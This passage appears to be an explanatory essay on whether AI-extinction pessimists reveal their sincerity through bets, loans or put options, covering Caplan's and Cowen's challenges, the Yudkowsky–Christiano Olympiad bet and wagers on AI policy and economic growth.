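Caplan waited nine years for a second pessimist, Colbourn, to take his bet. He then wrote that betting on the end of the world "is easy" once the optimist pays first. In a postscript, he added that he had never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, though he thought anyone who took such a forecast seriously obviously would. A LessWrong user had similarly argued that Yudkowsky should find almost any loan attractive if he expects never to repay it, and that if he refuses loans or keeps them small, he is probably less confident than he sounds.

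How much a refusal reveals depends on how likely sincere pessimists are to bet or borrow. Suppose an observer thinks a pessimist is equally likely to be sincere or exaggerating. If 90 percent of sincere pessimists would borrow heavily and only 2 percent of exaggerators would, then learning that the pessimist has not borrowed heavily should lower the observer's estimate that he is sincere from 50 percent to about 9 percent. If only 20 percent of sincere pessimists would borrow heavily, the estimate should fall only to about 45 percent. Caplan's "obviously" requires a figure like 90 percent, and pessimists have given several reasons to think the real figure is much lower.

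### Reasons not to borrow

A pessimist would be best served by a large, unsecured loan with no payments due until the end of its term, but such loans are rare. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, knew of no loan that would let anyone benefit substantially from predicting doom. That is a good reason not to expect pessimists to borrow massively, but many people can get a mortgage or a car loan, and a pessimist could at least take those and repay them slowly.

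Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, has written that money is valuable to him only before the "point of no return", after which it will be too late to change how AI turns out. For this reason, he reported, his family had not paid off its student loans, and he financed his car over the longest term he could get instead of paying cash. He had not looked into borrowing more because he found the research off-putting, though he said he would accept a low-interest loan of $10,000 if someone handed it to him. His behaviour fits his forecast, but plenty of people with no opinion about AI have student debt and a car loan. Fox's *Bets on an Extreme Future* makes the same point about pensions. Whether people save for retirement mostly depends on how prudent they are, so we learn little from it about what they expect from AI.

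A pessimist with real doubts must also plan for being wrong. Jeff Kaufman wrote in *AI Tweets* (2026) that AI has a very real chance of killing everyone, although he thinks it probably won't. He also wrote that most people should plan on only one to three more years of productive work, but he warned them not to live in a way that would leave them destitute if the timeline is longer.

This doubt matters more because extra spending brings diminishing benefits. Take someone who earns $50,000 a year and sees a chance p that the world will end in exactly ten years. Suppose he can borrow b dollars a year until then at a real rate of 5 percent, which is generous for an unsecured loan, and must repay 1.63b a year over the following ten years if the world survives. If an extra dollar is worth half as much to him when he is spending twice as much, his best choice of b satisfies

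1 / (50,000 + b) = (1 − p) × 1.63 / (50,000 − 1.63b)

If he puts the probability of extinction below about 39 percent, he should not borrow at all. At 50 percent he should borrow about $3,800 a year, which is not a massive amount. At 90 percent he should borrow about $23,400 a year, and he would have to live on about $12,000 a year if he was wrong. Caplan's question is therefore fair for a pessimist who claims 90 percent and can find a lender, but it has little force against one who claims 50 percent.

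Other pessimists say they don't need more money. Kokotajlo wrote that he didn't need more to continue his research, and that he would need quite a lot more to do significantly more good. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought there were already too few worthwhile projects to donate to, and reported taking a six-figure pay cut in 2022 to work on AI risk. The pay cut is better evidence of sincerity than a $100 bet. But Caplan asked why pessimists don't borrow to enjoy themselves, and a shortage of good projects doesn't explain that. (The same commenter had increased their own spending.) Colbourn, another pessimist, did have a use for more money, and accepted Grilo's €10,000 to fund a campaign.

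In 2007 Yudkowsky gave honesty as his reason for not borrowing from an unsuspecting bank. He would also have wanted any loan to include a clause cancelling the debt if a friendly AI transformed the world. A commenter replied that a bank that privately expected prices to fall would not warn a customer before selling him a thirty-year fixed-rate mortgage, so a borrower with an unusual reading of public facts owes the bank no warning either. That seems right if the borrower could repay in a world that survives. If he couldn't, he is hiding a risk from the lender, and Yudkowsky's concern about honesty is a good reason not to take the loan. An honest pessimist can therefore borrow only about as much as his future income would cover, which again rules out the massive borrowing Caplan had in mind.

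### Betting on a crash

Tyler Cowen, Caplan's colleague at George Mason University, poses a challenge that requires no lender. In Marginal Revolution's *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (2024), he asked why people who fear AI don't short the market, that is, hold investments that gain when share prices fall. He listed ten answers he had heard, including that nobody knows the date and that money is useless after the end, and dismissed them all as basic errors. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he suggested spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on out-of-the-money puts, which are options that pay only if prices fall a long way, and keeping the rest of one's money in shares. He argued that most of the bad scenarios include a period of alarm in which the holder could cash in. He suspected that people who won't buy the puts know deep down that AI "really won't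 be that bad after all".

Cowen was answering the journalist Tom Chivers, who expected AI to boost the economy enormously, with a smaller chance that it would kill everyone. Betting against shares would lose money if the economy boomed and be pointless if everyone died. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, reported that people worried about AI safety mostly give him bullish investment advice. They told him to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and some recommend options that pay off if the whole market soars. He wrote that they share the optimists' belief that AI will be transformative, and that for an investor this belief outweighs the chance of extinction.

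Cowen is right that someone can own both shares and puts, so being bullish is not enough reason to go without the puts. But the puts cost $50,000 to $100,000 over ten years if no crash comes. That is worth paying for a pessimist who expects a visible disaster that people survive, at least for a while. A pessimist who expects share prices to rise until a sudden end would be insuring against a crash he does not predict.

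Cowen finds such a sudden end hard to believe. In Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), he wrote that if markets will not fall at all beforehand, pessimists are predicting that neither events nor their own arguments will persuade any more investors. He asked why pessimists are already convinced if twenty more years of evidence would convince nobody else. He repeated the point in Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026), and added that someone who buys put options out of savings and dies before cashing them in has not had to live any less well.

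Yudkowsky had already told Chow and colleagues in 2023 that agreement would come too late to trade on. Cowen's inference also has a gap, because investors could come to believe the forecast without selling. Extinction would make cash as worthless as shares, so an investor who comes to believe in a 30 percent chance of it, and in enormous profits otherwise, has no reason to move from shares into cash. Pessimism could spread widely while prices kept rising. A pessimist who declines to buy the puts Cowen suggests may not expect a crash he could profit from. But if he also predicts years of escalating AI disasters, Cowen is right that he is being inconsistent.

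### Only the optimist can be proved right

Most of these bets are for such small sums that reputation is the larger stake. In a comment under Caplan's 2017 announcement, Silas Barta joked about people who signal their sincerity about the most important matters by betting trivial amounts. If people are still alive in 2030, Caplan can announce that he was right, and Yudkowsky will have lost in public, as the biologist Paul Ehrlich did in 1990 when he lost his bet that metals would become scarcer and more expensive.

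A pessimist could fairly lose some credibility if humanity survives. If one forecaster gives extinction by 2030 a 50 percent chance and another gives it almost none, survival should roughly double an observer's trust in the second relative to the first. But no observer would be left to make the opposite adjustment after extinction. Optimists win every extinction bet that anyone lives to settle, whether the risk was 1 percent or 50 percent, so survivors would see the same long run of optimists' wins in either case.

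A sincere pessimist therefore has a reason to refuse even a bet on good financial terms, unless he values the attention it brings now more than his credibility later, as Colbourn did. This reason does not apply to loans, because people do not present a car loan as a public test of a forecast.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

Pessimists can win bets on AI that settle while everyone is alive. In November 2021, Yudkowsky debated the speed of AI progress with Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, who expected smoother progress. They found one clear disagreement, over the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students with six very hard problems. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put the chance that an AI would win gold at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025 at under 8 percent, while Yudkowsky put it at 16 percent or more.

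Yudkowsky and Christiano staked credibility instead of money. Christiano proposed scoring it in bits, where one bit doubles a forecaster's weight relative to his rival's. Yudkowsky put the chance of an AI winning gold at 16%, and Christiano put it at 8%. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(16/8), or one bit. If none did, Christiano would gain only log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit, because both men had thought failure likely.

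In July 2025, Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, announced that Google DeepMind's system had reached that standard at the International Math Olympiad. OpenAI announced that its own model had solved the same five of the six problems, and Christiano confirmed that he had lost the bet. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that people could learn little about AI progress from the medals, because the five problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve and the sixth was much harder than any it had solved. Christiano had separately given a 4 percent chance to an AI solving the hardest problem at one of these Olympiads, and neither system solved it in 2025. But he had also been wrong about the pace of progress. Before the contest, he wrote in a comment on the prediction market *Will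 an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

Yudkowsky's win is some evidence about how fast AI improves and, more weakly, about whose forecasts to trust. Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 percent to perhaps 40. He also warned that the bet had little bearing on their deeper dispute over whether progress is continuous. The bet did not test whether AI would cause extinction, since someone could have been certain that AI would win the gold medal and also that it is harmless.

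Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for other bets and found hardly any. Christiano wrote that they could not find clean disagreements "that would resolve before the end of days". Yudkowsky had named some events that he thought were more likely if Christiano's view was right, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the end was too close for four years of growth to happen first. Yudkowsky would then be paid just before everyone died, which Christiano found unsatisfying.

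Yudkowsky's defenders say that he claims to know where AI is heading but not what it will do each year, as a physicist could have predicted a Moon landing without knowing the date. He offered to bet against a portfolio of Christiano's more detailed predictions. A critic on LessWrong replied that this left Christiano with all the risk of making specific predictions, and that a theory with no distinctive near-term predictions deserves less trust. The critic has a point about how much credit Yudkowsky's theory has earned, but people can sincerely believe a theory that is hard to test.

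### Bets on laws and on growth

Simon Lermen, replying to Cowen and Caplan on LessWrong, suggested that pessimists bet that protective policies will pass, such as an American moratorium on data centres or an agreement between the United States and China on advanced AI. The pessimist would then win money if the policy passes, in which case he expects to live long enough to spend it, and lose money if it fails, in which case he expects to die sooner.

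Suppose he gives a moratorium a 10 percent chance of passing, and humanity an 80 percent chance of survival with it and 20 percent without. A contract pays $1, after the danger has passed, if the moratorium became law. If he would otherwise have saved the money until then, he should be willing to pay up to

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.31

That is 31 cents for a contract he thinks has a one-in-ten chance of paying out. But if he would otherwise have spent the money at once, he should pay no more than 8 cents, because he gives up the spending for certain and collects only if the law passes and he survives. Lermen's scheme therefore suits pessimists who save, and Caplan would already call those pessimists inconsistent.

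A commenter raised a different difficulty for pessimists who would bet on whether an AI law passes and use the winnings to reduce the danger. Money may do the most good when a decent law has narrowly passed or failed, and little when the policy is excellent or hopeless, so it isn't clear which side they should take. The contract's price would reflect both the law's chances of passing and buyers' opinions of how much it would help. The bet would settle when the law passed or the deadline expired, and nobody would learn whether AI would have killed people without the law.

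Caplan also has a bet on economic upheaval with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell. Under the terms in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year up to the end of 2044, world output is plausibly at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it, after inflation. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Karnofsky trusted Caplan to judge the outcome. Karnofsky breaks even if his chance of winning is one in six. Quadrupling output over twenty years would take average growth of about 7.2 percent a year, and Karnofsky believes his side would have lost in every earlier twenty-year period in history.

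This is an ordinary bet, so Karnofsky cannot collect after extinction, and the terms cancel the stakes if either man dies before it is resolved. All his expected winnings therefore come from upheavals that people survive. The bet also does not distinguish good outcomes from bad, because he wins equally from a boom or a collapse. Caplan agreed to count goods that uncontrolled AIs make for their own purposes, so some of the "feast" might be useless to humans.

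Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) reported a much larger wager on growth alone. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet that American output per person, after inflation, will rise by at least 15 percent in a single year by the end of 2033. They staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho, so they break even if the chance of such a rise is 20 percent. They would win whether such a boom made everyone rich or came a year or two before AI killed everyone.
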